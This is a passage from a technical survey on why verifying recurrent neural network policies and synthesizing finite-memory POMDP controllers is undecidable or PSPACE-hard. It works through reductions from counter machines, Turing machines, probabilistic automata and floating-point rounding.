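| $q_3$ | Add 1 to counter 2, go to $q_2$ |

It raises counter 1 to 2, transfers that amount to counter 2 one unit at a time, and halts after seven steps.

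### A network that checks a claimed run

Alsmann and Lange translate each Minsky machine into a state space model that accepts an input sequence only if the sequence encodes a complete halting run. Each input symbol encodes a proposed step, consisting of an action and the control state the machine enters after it. The model checks these steps rather than running the machine itself. The example machine needs five symbols, one for each move in its program.

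The model has three layers. The first keeps the two counters by adding 1, $-1$ or 0 to each, as the input symbol dictates.

The second layer recovers the previous control state, which the current symbol does not mention. It holds one number for each control state, with the update

$$h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the machine is now in that control state and 0 otherwise. This is the update that packs a whole input history into one number, but here only the last two entries matter. They determine which of four separate ranges $h_t$ lies in:

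| In the state now? | In it one step earlier? | Range of $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 to 1/12 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1 to 13/12 |
| Yes | Yes | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The ranges have gaps between them, so a small ReLU network can tell them apart exactly. The network then tests whether the machine's program contains the claimed move, whether a subtraction has taken a counter below 0, and whether a counter that is supposed to be 0 is 0. The result is 0 for a legal step and positive for an illegal one.

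The third layer adds up these results. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the current control state is the final one. On the example machine's halting run, it computes the following values.

| Step | Input symbol | Counters | Previous state | Error total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added to counter 1, now in $q_1$ | (1, 0) | $q_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | Added to counter 1, now in $q_2$ | (2, 0) | $q_1$ | 0 |
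| 3 | Subtracted from counter 1, now in $q_3$ | (1, 0) | $q_2$ | 0 |
| 4 | Added to counter 2, now in $q_2$ | (1, 1) | $q_3$ | 0 |
| 5 | Subtracted from counter 1, now in $q_3$ | (0, 1) | $q_2$ | 0 |
| 6 | Added to counter 2, now in $q_2$ | (0, 2) | $q_3$ | 0 |
| 7 | Counter 1 is 0, now in $q_f$ | (0, 2) | $q_2$ | 0 |

The number for $q_2$ takes the values 0, 1, 0.25, 1.0625, 0.2656, 1.0664 and 0.2666 (rounded to four places). At step 7 it lies between 1/4 and 1/3, so the machine was in $q_2$ one step earlier, and the program includes a move from $q_2$ to $q_f$.

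A shorter sequence might list steps 1 and 2 and then "counter 1 is 0, now in $q_f$". Counter 1 is 2 at that point, so the error total rises to 1. The total can never fall, so the model rejects this sequence and every continuation of it.

The starting configuration is fixed and each configuration has only one legal next step, so the model accepts exactly one sequence if the machine halts and none if the machine runs forever. The model stays small however long the run is. Each layer has $2|Q|+9$ numbers for a machine with $|Q|$ control states, or 19 in the example. An algorithm that could decide whether such a model accepts at least one input would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

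### A crash that depends on halting

To turn the model into a policy, we reuse the environment from the integer-programming example, now with one state for each input symbol. The policy takes the action "unsafe" when the network accepts and "continue" otherwise.

With the example machine there are five symbols, and a crash requires the right one at each of the first seven steps, so the probability of a crash is $5^{-7}$, or 1 in 78,125. For a machine that never halts, the probability is 0. The policy therefore meets the requirement $P_{\leq 0}(\Diamond\,\text{crash})$ exactly when the machine runs forever, so checking whether a given policy meets it is undecidable.

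The reduction also works for a ReLU recurrent policy if the network stores each counter as two totals, one of additions and one of subtractions, and computes their difference only when it tests the counter. These totals never become negative. With a single stored value, the ReLU would turn $-1$ into 0, and the network would lose a subtraction from an empty counter.

A verifier that checks all sequences of length 1, then length 2, and so on will eventually find a crash if the policy can crash, but it will run forever if the policy is safe. It could stop early if it could compute, from the description of the policy, a length by which any first crash must occur. No algorithm can compute such a length for every policy, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Checking a longer horizon can therefore find more faults, but in general it does not prove that the policy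 is safe for all horizons.

The proof needs little numerical precision. After $t$ inputs neither counter exceeds $t$, so each needs only about $\log_2 t$ bits, or 20 bits for a million steps and 30 for a billion. Six bits are enough for the numbers in the second layer, because they still separate the four ranges. Alsmann and Lange conclude that the problem remains undecidable even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The precision does have to grow, because a counter with a fixed number of bits eventually overflows.

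### Networks that run programs themselves

*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) linked recurrent networks to the halting problem by constructing a network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Their 1992 paper, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, reduced the number of units to 1,058.

Each unit applies the saturated-linear function $\sigma$, which returns 0 for inputs below 0, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. A Turing machine works on a tape of symbols, which one can cut at the current position into two stacks. The network stores each stack of bits as one number $q$ between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Three simple formulas then handle a stack:

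- putting a bit $v$ on top changes $q$ to $\frac14 q + \frac14(2v+1)$;
- $\sigma(4q-2)$ is the top bit;
- removing a top bit $v$ changes $q$ to $4q-(2v+1)$.

For example, a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has the value $3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. Reading it gives $\sigma(1.25) = 1$. Removing the 1 leaves $3.25 - 3 = 0.25$, the value of a stack containing only a 0.

The weights in this construction are rational numbers. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that a network whose weights are all integers is only as powerful as a finite automaton. This is because, with integer weights, a saturated-linear unit that starts at 0 or 1 can only take those two values.

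Siegelmann and Sontag concluded that it is undecidable whether a given unit ever takes the value 0. But they call the question decidable for networks of hard threshold units, because such a network has finitely many states.

Their network reads its input first and then keeps running for as long as the program needs. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) treats this as a caveat, because networks in deep learning usually take one step per input symbol. The caveat matters less for a policy, which receives a new observation at every step. A run can be any length, so the number of updates has no limit, and the network can ignore the observations while it computes.

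### Thresholds and softmax

The crash example assumes that the policy always takes the highest-scoring action. A softmax policy could crash even if the machine never halts. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem that covers this case in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. They study single-layer ReLU networks with rational weights and a softmax output that generate text one symbol at a time. They ask, among other questions, whether a given network stops with probability 1.

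The proof adapts the simulation by Siegelmann and Sontag. Since $\sigma(y) = \mathrm{relu}(y) - \mathrm{relu}(y-1)$, two ReLUs can replace each saturated-linear unit. The network simulates a Turing machine and at each step chooses between "continue" and "stop". Until the machine halts, the score of "continue" at step $t$ is $t+1$ and the score of "stop" is $-(t+1)$, counting steps from 0. The probability of stopping at that step is then

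$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2(t+1)}},$$

which is 11.9% at step 0, 1.8% at step 1 and 0.2% at step 2. If the machine never halts, the probability of ever stopping is only about 14%.

If the machine halts at step $T$, another unit starts to raise the score of "stop". The two scores are equal at step $3T+5$, and after that "stop" is more likely. Its probability keeps rising towards 1, so the network eventually stops with probability 1.

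The same network can serve as a policy in an environment with just two states, "running" and "goal", where "stop" leads to the goal. It satisfies

$$P_{\geq 0.95}(\Diamond\,\text{goal})$$

exactly when the Turing machine halts. The threshold is the one in the grid task, and any other threshold between 14% and 100% would work too. No algorithm can therefore decide such requirements for all softmax policies, even in a two-state environment that the agent observes completely.

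Chen and colleagues also consider networks that are certain to stop. An algorithm can find the most probable string of such a network by adding up the probabilities of more and more strings until the probability left over is too small for any other string to be more probable. But no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of that string, so none bounds the time the search takes either.

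### How little the hardness requires

The 1992 network that simulates a universal Turing machine has about a thousand units, but undecidability does not require a large hidden state. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, repeatedly apply one ReLU network to a vector of four numbers between 0 and 1. The network receives no observations, and each hidden layer has at most four units, though the number of layers grows with the machine it simulates. The question is whether the vector can enter a given target region from some point in a given starting region.

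A starting region is a box or a similar shape, as when a designer knows each initial value only to within some tolerance. Most points in such a box do not encode a tape, because their base-4 digits include 0 or 2. From such a point, a network might reach the target even though the machine never halts. In the construction by Bournez and colleagues, the fourth number becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never decreases, so the target region can exclude these runs.

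The problem is NP-complete if the step limit is written in unary, like the fixed-length problem for state space models. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. If the simulated machine is universal, a single fixed network is enough, and only the starting point changes between instances.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, prove that verifying recurrent agents in partially observable environments is decidable for temporal-logic formulas that look a fixed number of steps ahead and undecidable for LTL in general. Their environments have real-valued states, each with a set of possible next states but no probabilities, so a formula must hold on every run. The theorem assumes that finitely many linear inequalities describe both the environment and the agents, which allows ReLU networks.

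That theorem alone would not show that the difficulty comes from the recurrent policy, because an environment with real-valued states can itself simulate a Turing machine, for instance by applying the four-number network at each step. Even an agent without memory is then impossible to verify in general. The reductions from Minsky and Turing machines above use finite environments, so the unlimited memory can only come from the policy.

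| Source | Network | Numbers | Undecidable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Saturated-linear units | Exact rationals | Does a given unit ever take the value 0? |
| Chen and colleagues | One layer of ReLUs, with softmax | Exact rationals in the hidden state | Does the network stop with probability 1? |
| Alsmann and Lange | State space models | Exact, or precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Does the model accept any input? |
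| Hosseini and colleagues | Piecewise-linear agents | Exact reals | Does every run satisfy an LTL formula? |
| Bournez and colleagues | ReLU network of width 4, applied repeatedly | Exact, with rational weights | Can a run enter the target region? |

### LSTM policies

None of these proofs directly covers the LSTM layers that Carr and colleagues use in their policies. Besides its output, an LSTM carries a vector $c_t$ of cell values, with the update

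$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old value remains, and the input gate $i_t$ determines how much of the new value $\tilde c_t$ enters. Both gates are sigmoid functions, with values strictly between 0 and 1, and $\tilde c_t$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1.

Theorists often study an idealised version, the saturated LSTM, in which the gates are exactly 0 or 1 and the new values are $-1$ or 1. When both gates are 1, a cell adds or subtracts one. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) describes this network as very similar to a counter machine that can compare its counters with fixed numbers. That is enough to check a claimed run of a Minsky machine, because the input symbol determines how each counter changes. Verifying saturated LSTM policies is therefore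 also undecidable.

Ordinary gates lose a little of a stored value at each step. If the weighted sum entering a forget gate is 10, the gate's value is about 0.99995, and a stored 1 shrinks to about 0.64 after 10,000 steps. Larger weights slow the loss, but a halting run can be longer than any limit chosen in advance, and the weights have to work for the whole run. Chen and colleagues suggest that their results carry over to LSTMs but do not prove it.

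Bournez and colleagues point out that exact verification of networks with smooth activations, such as sigmoids, leads to equations with exponentials, and whether an algorithm can solve these in general depends on unproved hypotheses. They therefore study a version with a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the target region and "no" if all outputs stay more than $2\delta$ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. Even this version is NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks of width 6 over a bounded horizon given in unary. Their networks apply an activation function to weighted sums, whereas an LSTM also multiplies gates by cell values, so the result is strong evidence, but not a proof, that the problem is also hard for LSTMs.

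### The objection that computers are finite

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A deployed network might keep each hidden value in 32 bits, for example, so it has finitely many hidden states, and the undecidability theorems do not apply to it. However, there can still be far too many states to search.

If a policy has 64 hidden units with 32 bits each, its hidden state consists of 2,048 bits and can take

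$$2^{2048} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{616}$$

values. An LSTM of the same size also has 64 cell values, which brings the number to $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$.

The number of possible hidden states limits the length of the sequences a verifier has to check. Suppose a network accepts a sequence and has the same hidden state after the third input as after the eighth. Deleting inputs four to eight leaves a shorter sequence that the network also accepts, because the remaining inputs start from the same hidden state. Any sequence longer than the number of hidden states must repeat a state, so the shortest accepted sequence is no longer than that number. Alsmann and Lange give the bound $2^{2Ldb}$ for a model with $L$ layers of $d$ numbers and $b$ bits per number. When the policy acts in an environment, the verifier has to look for repeated pairs of environment state and hidden state, which multiplies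 the bound by at most the number of environment states.

The search needs very little memory, because one can guess the observations one at a time and keep only the current pair and a step counter. For the 64-unit network and the 10,000-state grid, these take about half a kilobyte.

A real computer cannot guess, but a theorem by Walter Savitch gives a method that doesn't need to. To check whether one pair can lead to another within $2^k$ steps, the method tries every midpoint and checks whether the run can cover each half within $2^{k-1}$ steps. It checks the halves one after the other in the same memory, which is why the problem is in PSPACE. The whole calculation fits into a few megabytes, but there are too many midpoints for it to finish in a feasible time.

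### Six bits are enough for PSPACE-hardness

Alsmann and Lange prove a matching lower bound by reusing the network from their binary-horizon proof. This network reads a finite run backwards and checks it against an LTL formula.

For example, the network can check the formula $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ on a four-step run in which $a$ is true at steps 1 and 2, $b$ is true at step 3, and neither is true at step 4. Reading from the end, the network gives the formula the value 0 at step 4, then 1 at steps 3, 2 and 1, and accepts. If $a$ were false at step 2, the value would return to 0 at that step and stay at 0 at step 1.

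Each truth value needs one bit, and six bits are enough to recover a previous truth value for the operator $\bigcirc$, so the width of the numbers does not depend on the formula. A longer formula only requires more numbers, and 100 truth values can take $2^{100}$ combinations.

Together with the polynomial-space search, this shows that deciding whether a diagonal state space model accepts at least one input is PSPACE-complete for every constant width of six bits or more. For time-invariant models, Alsmann and Lange again prove only NP-hardness, this time with the width as part of the input.

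As in the binary-horizon case, the lower bound also applies to ReLU policies with several layers in their update. An environment that tosses a fair coin at every step produces every finite bit sequence with positive probability. If each group of a few bits encodes one step of a run, the policy can check the formula against the encoded run and take the unsafe action when the formula is true. The policy can crash exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so proving that a fixed-width ReLU policy never crashes is PSPACE-complete.

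Fixed-width arithmetic also stops the leak in LSTM gates. In a standard 32-bit implementation, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so a cell can keep a bit unchanged indefinitely. By storing bits and combining them with its gates, an LSTM can then simulate any computation that fits in its memory. Verifying that a 32-bit LSTM policy never crashes is therefore PSPACE-hard as well, even though the leak prevents the simplest proof for LSTMs with exact arithmetic.

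### Adding the environment and the formula

A recurrent policy with fixed-width numbers is a finite-state controller with one node for each possible hidden state. Its product with the environment and the formula's automaton is finite, so the verification procedure for controllers applies unchanged. The procedure's linear equations have rational coefficients because the policy's action probabilities are machine numbers. Verification is therefore decidable for every finite POMDP, LTL formula and rational threshold.

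On the ten-by-ten grid, an eight-node controller led to 240,000 unknowns. With the 64-unit network, the count is up to

$$10{,}000 \times 3 \times 2^{2048} \approx 9.7 \times 10^{620}.$$

Algorithms can solve a system of $N$ linear equations with memory polynomial in $\log N$ by recomputing coefficients when needed instead of storing all the equations at once. For a fixed formula, even exact threshold checking is therefore in PSPACE, though the running time is again impractical.

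A much smaller network, with four hidden units of four bits each, has 65,536 possible hidden states, which gives about two billion product states on the grid. Current model checkers can handle some Markov chains of that size, but a fifth unit would multiply the number of states by 16. If a larger network reaches only a small fraction of its possible hidden states, a search from the initial state can finish early. However, the PSPACE result means that no efficient method can exploit this in every case unless P equals PSPACE.

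### Proofs about a different network

A verifier can avoid the enormous finite problem by treating the network's values as real numbers, since real arithmetic obeys simple laws that the verifier can use. But the deployed network rounds its results, so a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for it.

A small policy shows how this can fail. It counts its steps with $n_t = n_{t-1} + 1$, keeps the previous count in a second hidden unit, and takes the unsafe action if

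$$\mathrm{relu}\big(1 - (n_t - n_{t-1})\big) > 0.$$

In exact arithmetic, the difference is always 1, so the policy is safe forever. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, cannot represent $2^{24}+1$, so the sum rounds back to $2^{24}$ and the count stops at 16,777,216. At the next step, the difference is 0 and the policy takes the unsafe action. At ten decisions per second, this happens after a little more than 19 days.

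*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the same rounding error to show that results depend on the number format: $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Results also depend on the order of operations. In double precision with rounding down, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Two computers that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get different hidden states, and the recurrent update carries the difference into later steps. The paper argues that existing sound verifiers bound the wrong quantity, the output of the full-precision model.

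Rounding can also invalidate properties of a network's components. With exact numbers, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, so a verifier can bound it on an interval by evaluating the endpoints. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit implementation sometimes decreases, so a value inside the interval can exceed the upper bound computed from the endpoints.

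That paper's alternative is to verify the code that computes the network, including its rounding. This addresses the deployed system, but earlier attempts to apply software verifiers to neural network code had mixed results. A verifier can also use real arithmetic and prove a margin larger than the total rounding error. For a recurrent policy, the error bound has to hold over the whole run. In the step-counting example, no margin is large enough, because the exact score of the unsafe test is 0 at every step but the machine's score eventually jumps to 1.

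## Finding a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement

Recurrent policies are hard to verify because of what their hidden states can store. Synthesis, the search for a policy that meets the requirement, is hard for a different reason. Even if the designer accepts only finite-state controllers, which are easy to verify, no algorithm can always tell whether a suitable one exists. This is true even when the environments are small and the agent observes nothing.

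### Automata that accept words with some probability

The proof comes from the theory of probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin began to study in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one symbol at a time. Each symbol $\sigma$ has a matrix $M_\sigma$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ on reading $\sigma$. Let the row vector $\pi$ contain the starting probabilities, and let the column vector $f$ have a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The automaton then accepts the word $\sigma_1\sigma_2\dots\sigma_m$ with probability

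$$\pi\, M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2} \cdots M_{\sigma_m}\, f.$$

Computing this number for a given word takes only a few matrix multiplications. The emptiness problem is to decide whether it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ for at least one word, and there are infinitely many words to try. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm solves this problem for any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda found the first proof in 1969, although most later papers credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduces their argument.

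A small automaton shows how much a probability can store. It has two states, "off" and "on", starts in "off", and accepts if it ends in "on". A 1 switches it from off to on with probability 1/2 and has no effect if it is already on. A 0 switches it from on to off with probability 1/2 and has no effect if it is already off. If $p$ is the probability that the automaton is on before it reads the symbol $x$, the probability afterwards is

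$$\frac{p + x}{2}.$$

The word 1, 0, 1 takes $p$ from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and then to 0.625, which are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101 in binary. Each new symbol moves the earlier digits one place to the right and becomes the first digit after the point, much as Alsmann and Lange's update stores an input history in one hidden number. The automaton has only two states, on and off, but its acceptance probability encodes the whole word.

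Among words of length $n$, the word made up entirely of 1s has the highest acceptance probability, $1 - 2^{-n}$. Six 1s give about 0.984 and seven give about 0.992, so a threshold of 0.99 requires at least seven symbols. No word reaches probability 1, because the automaton can stay off at every 1 it reads.

### An agent that sees nothing

Every probabilistic automaton can be converted into a POMDP. Its states become environment states, its symbols become actions, and all states produce the same observation. An additional action, "stop", leads to a goal state if the automaton is in an accepting state and to a dead end otherwise.

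Since the observations carry no information, a deterministic policy is a fixed list of actions. If the policy stops, this list is a word followed by "stop", and the probability of reaching the goal is the automaton's acceptance probability for that word. A randomised policy amounts to drawing a word at random, so its success probability is an average over words and can't exceed $\lambda$ unless some word's acceptance probability does. Some policy therefore reaches the goal with probability above $\lambda$ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above $\lambda$.

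This is how Madani, Hanks and Condon prove that plan existence is undecidable in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999). They obtain similar results for policies that maximise total, discounted or average reward, and for policies that must avoid certain states.

To exceed a threshold of 0.99 in the two-state automaton, a deterministic controller needs eight memory nodes, seven that choose 1 and one that chooses "stop". With fewer nodes, it would return to an earlier node before reading enough ones and then repeat the same actions forever. A threshold of 0.999999 requires 21 nodes, and the number grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1.

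Randomisation can replace the counting in this case. A one-node controller that chooses 1 with probability $q$ and "stop" with probability $1-q$ succeeds with probability $q/(2-q)$, which is just above 0.99 at $q = 0.995$. This works because every symbol is the same. Randomisation cannot replace the memory when the order of the symbols matters, as it does in the undecidability proofs.

The two-state automaton is an easy instance, because the answer is yes for any threshold below 1 and a logarithm gives the number of ones needed. Hard instances arise when an automaton compares two such numbers.

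### From matching words to acceptance probabilities

Nasu and Honda start from Post's Correspondence Problem, which is undecidable. An instance is a list of pairs of words $(v_1,w_1), (v_2,w_2), \dots$, and the question is whether some nonempty sequence of pair numbers produces the same string from the first words as from the second words. Pairs may occur more than once. For example, let

$$(v_1,w_1) = (1,\ 101), \qquad (v_2,w_2) = (011,\ 1).$$

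The sequence 1, 2 is a solution because the first words give $1\cdot 011 = 1011$ and the second words $101 \cdot 1 = 1011$.

An automaton can test such a sequence by running two copies of the two-state machine. On reading pair number $i$, one copy processes all the digits of $v_i$ and the other all the digits of $w_i$, each in a single step. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the probabilities that the first and second copy are on. New digits enter at the front, so the automaton has to read the pair numbers in reverse order. After it reads 2 and then 1, both probabilities are 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. Different strings give different probabilities if all words end in 1, and inserting a 1 after every digit of every word ensures that they do.

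The automaton cannot read off $\phi$ and $\psi$, since each run only shows whether a copy is on or off. Instead, it makes its own acceptance probability depend on the difference. With probability 1/2, it runs both copies independently and accepts if both end up on. With probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies of the first machine and accepts unless both end up on, and with probability 1/4 it does the same with the second machine. The total is

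$$\tfrac12\phi\psi + \tfrac14(1-\phi^2) + \tfrac14(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\phi-\psi)^2.$$

This equals 1/2 if $\phi = \psi$ and is smaller otherwise:

| Pair numbers read | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.496 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 | 0.465 |

An algorithm that could decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/2 would therefore solve Post's problem. The proof then extends this result to "more than 1/2" by adding an acceptance probability small enough that no wrong sequence exceeds the threshold.

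The automaton in this proof has about a dozen states. Rote fixes a single automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols and shows that the problem remains undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. Adding a goal and a dead end gives a POMDP with 13 environment states, compared with 10,000 for the ten-by-ten grid, so the problem can be undecidable even when the environment is small.

### Tolerating errors does not help

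In the construction from Post's problem, a wrong sequence can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty. Their proof, which Rote also explains, instead translates a two-counter machine into an automaton that accepts some word with probability above 0.99 if the machine halts, and accepts every word with probability at most 0.01 if the machine runs forever.

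The word describes a run of the machine, with a counter value of $n$ written as a block of $n$ identical symbols. A finite automaton can check nearly everything about this description, including the control states and the first configuration. It cannot compare the lengths of two long blocks exactly, so it uses random coin flips to compare them.

To test whether blocks of lengths $i$ and $j$ are equally long, the automaton first computes the difference modulo 12, which detects every difference that is not a multiple of 12. For the remaining cases, it uses four coins. It flips the first coin twice for each symbol in the first block, the second coin twice for each symbol in the second block, and the third and fourth coins once each for every symbol in either block. Only heads on the first or second coin counts as evidence that the lengths are different, and only heads on the third or fourth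 counts as evidence that they are the same. The test is inconclusive if both kinds of evidence appear or neither does.

If $i = j$, the automaton flips every coin $2i$ times, so both verdicts are equally likely. For lengths 10 and 22, it flips the first coin 20 times and each of the two "same" coins 32 times. Twenty heads in a row are $2^{12}$ times as likely as 32, so even with two "same" coins, "different" is at least $2^{11}$ times as likely as "same".

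Almost every test is inconclusive, so the word repeats the description of the run many times. The automaton accepts as soon as every test in one copy gives "same", and it rejects once there have been ten copies in which every test gives "different". For a genuine halting run, these two outcomes are equally likely in each copy, so the probability of ten "different" copies before the first "same" copy is $1/1024$. For a false description, rejection is far more likely. Rote estimates that a run of $m$ steps requires roughly $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ copies, or about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ for seven steps.

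The automaton never leaves its accepting state, so that state can serve as the goal in the corresponding POMDP. A controller can then repeat the description forever with one memory node per symbol, without having to count the copies. The number of nodes still depends on the length of the halting run, which no algorithm can bound in advance for every machine.

Condon, Madani and Hanks returned to the subject in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) that no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP, even if an error of 1/3 is allowed.

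Approximation is possible for some other objectives. With discounted rewards, an algorithm can ignore everything after a sufficiently late step because the remaining rewards are too small to matter. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the best probability of staying safe forever can also be approximated in all POMDPs. The exact threshold question is still undecidable for safety. If the best probability equals the threshold, even arbitrarily close approximations can't settle the question.

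### Why limiting the policy to finite memory does not help

Suppose a policy that uses its whole history reaches the goal with probability above $\lambda$. The probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps approaches the overall probability as $k$ grows, so it exceeds $\lambda$ at some finite $k$. Only finitely many observation sequences can occur in those $k$ steps. A controller with one memory node for each sequence can choose the same actions as the policy up to step $k$ and any actions afterwards, so it also reaches the goal with probability above $\lambda$.

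Some policy therefore exceeds $\lambda$ if and only if some finite-state controller does. An algorithm that decides whether such a controller exists would also decide whether such a policy exists, which is undecidable. The argument requires a strict inequality, because a probability can approach $\lambda$ without exceeding it at any finite step. But a requirement such as $P_{\geq 0.95}(\Diamond\,\text{goal})$ is also undecidable for finite-state controllers, because 0.95 lies in the gap between 0.01 and 0.99, where "at least" and "more than" give the same answer.

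Safety needs another argument, because no finite part of a run proves that the agent will stay safe forever. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* supplies it by considering the set $W$ of beliefs from which some policy stays safe with probability 1. The proof has three steps:

- a single finite-memory policy keeps the agent safe with probability 1 from every belief in $W$;
- under any policy, the probability of staying safe forever without ever entering $W$ is 0;
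- a policy that is safe with probability above $\lambda$ therefore enters $W$ with probability above $\lambda$, and already does so within some finite number of steps.

A controller can copy the original policy for that number of steps and then switch to the finite-memory policy for $W$.

Given these results, a program can confirm that a suitable policy exists by checking all deterministic controllers with one node, then two, and so on. It will eventually find one that exceeds the threshold if any policy does, but otherwise it will run forever. Unbounded verification of a recurrent policy has the opposite problem, since a search will eventually find any possible crash but never confirm that a policy is safe.

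### When unlimited memory makes a difference

For requirements about endless repetition, finite memory can be a real restriction. The two-state automaton provides an example if the agent can submit its word again and again. After each submission, the automaton returns to "off". A submission fails if the automaton was off at that moment. The requirement is to submit infinitely often but fail only finitely often:

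$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{submit} \ \wedge\ \Diamond\Box\,\neg\text{fail}.$$

A policy with unlimited memory can submit $n$ ones in its $n$-th submission. The $n$-th submission fails with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of failures is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$. Because this is finite, with probability 1 the policy fails only finitely often and meets the requirement.

A finite-state controller cannot keep lengthening its words. If it submits infinitely often, its probability of failure does not shrink towards 0, and it fails infinitely often with probability 1. Every finite-state controller therefore meets the requirement with probability 0. A recurrent policy with exact arithmetic can do the necessary counting. A recurrent policy with finite-precision arithmetic is formally a finite-state controller, so it violates the requirement, although it may count so high that nobody would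 ever see it fail.

### Requirements with probability 1

Restricting policies to finite memory makes the problem decidable if the requirement has to hold with probability 1. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) proves this for omega-regular requirements, which include everything LTL can express. It uses a standard form in which each environment state has a natural number, called its priority, and the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often must be even. For instance, if the states in $A$ have priority 0 and all others have priority 1, the requirement is $\Box\Diamond A$.

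A finite-state controller induces a finite Markov chain. Whether the requirement holds with probability 1 in that chain depends only on which transitions are possible, so changing a transition probability from 0.5 to 0.001 has no effect. The encodings in the undecidability proofs no longer work because they store words in the digits of a probability.

A solution also cannot require arbitrarily large memory. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if any finite-state controller succeeds in a POMDP with $|S|$ states and $d$ priorities, then so does one with at most

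$$2^{3 \cdot d \cdot |S|}$$

memory nodes. For five states and two priorities, this is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Many POMDPs need far less memory, and in the five-state example two nodes are enough to reach the goal with probability 1. In the worst case, however, the number of nodes does grow exponentially.

To obtain the bound, the proof takes any successful controller and merges many of its memory nodes. At each merged node, the new controller chooses at random among all the actions that the original controller used at the corresponding nodes. The hard part is showing that these extra actions don't lead the agent out of the sets of states in which the original controller met the requirement. An agent sometimes needs to remember more than the set of environment states it considers possible. Chatterjee and colleagues give a POMDP in which a finite-state controller succeeds with probability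 1, but no policy that remembers only this set does.

Deciding whether a suitable finite-memory controller exists is EXPTIME-complete. With unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable for omega-regular requirements in general. For the simpler requirement of visiting a set of states infinitely often, it is EXPTIME-complete whether or not memory must be finite.

If the agent sees nothing, the corresponding problem for words is somewhat easier. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, report that deciding whether an automaton accepts some word with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm only has to track the set of states the automaton could be in. For the two-state automaton, this set always contains "off", so it accepts no word with probability 1.

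### A fixed number of memory nodes

A designer can also fix the controller's size in advance, which leaves a finite number of deterministic candidates. On the grid, with four actions, 256 observations and eight memory nodes, there are up to $(4 \cdot 8)^{8 \cdot 256}$, or about $10^{3082}$, ways to choose an action and a next node for every combination of node and observation. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the problem is known to be NP-complete.

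Randomised controllers of a fixed size form a continuum, so the designer has to solve for unknown probabilities. In the five-state example, a one-node controller that goes up with probability $p < 1$ succeeds with probability $(1+2p)/3$, so the 0.9 requirement means that $p$ must be at least 0.85. Larger controllers introduce more unknowns and products of unknowns. Deciding whether such a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution is a problem in the existential theory of the reals. Algorithms exist for this problem, and its complexity class, ETR, lies between NP and PSPACE. Carr and colleagues cite a result by Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2021) that finding suitable values for the unknown probabilities of a Markov chain is ETR-complete.

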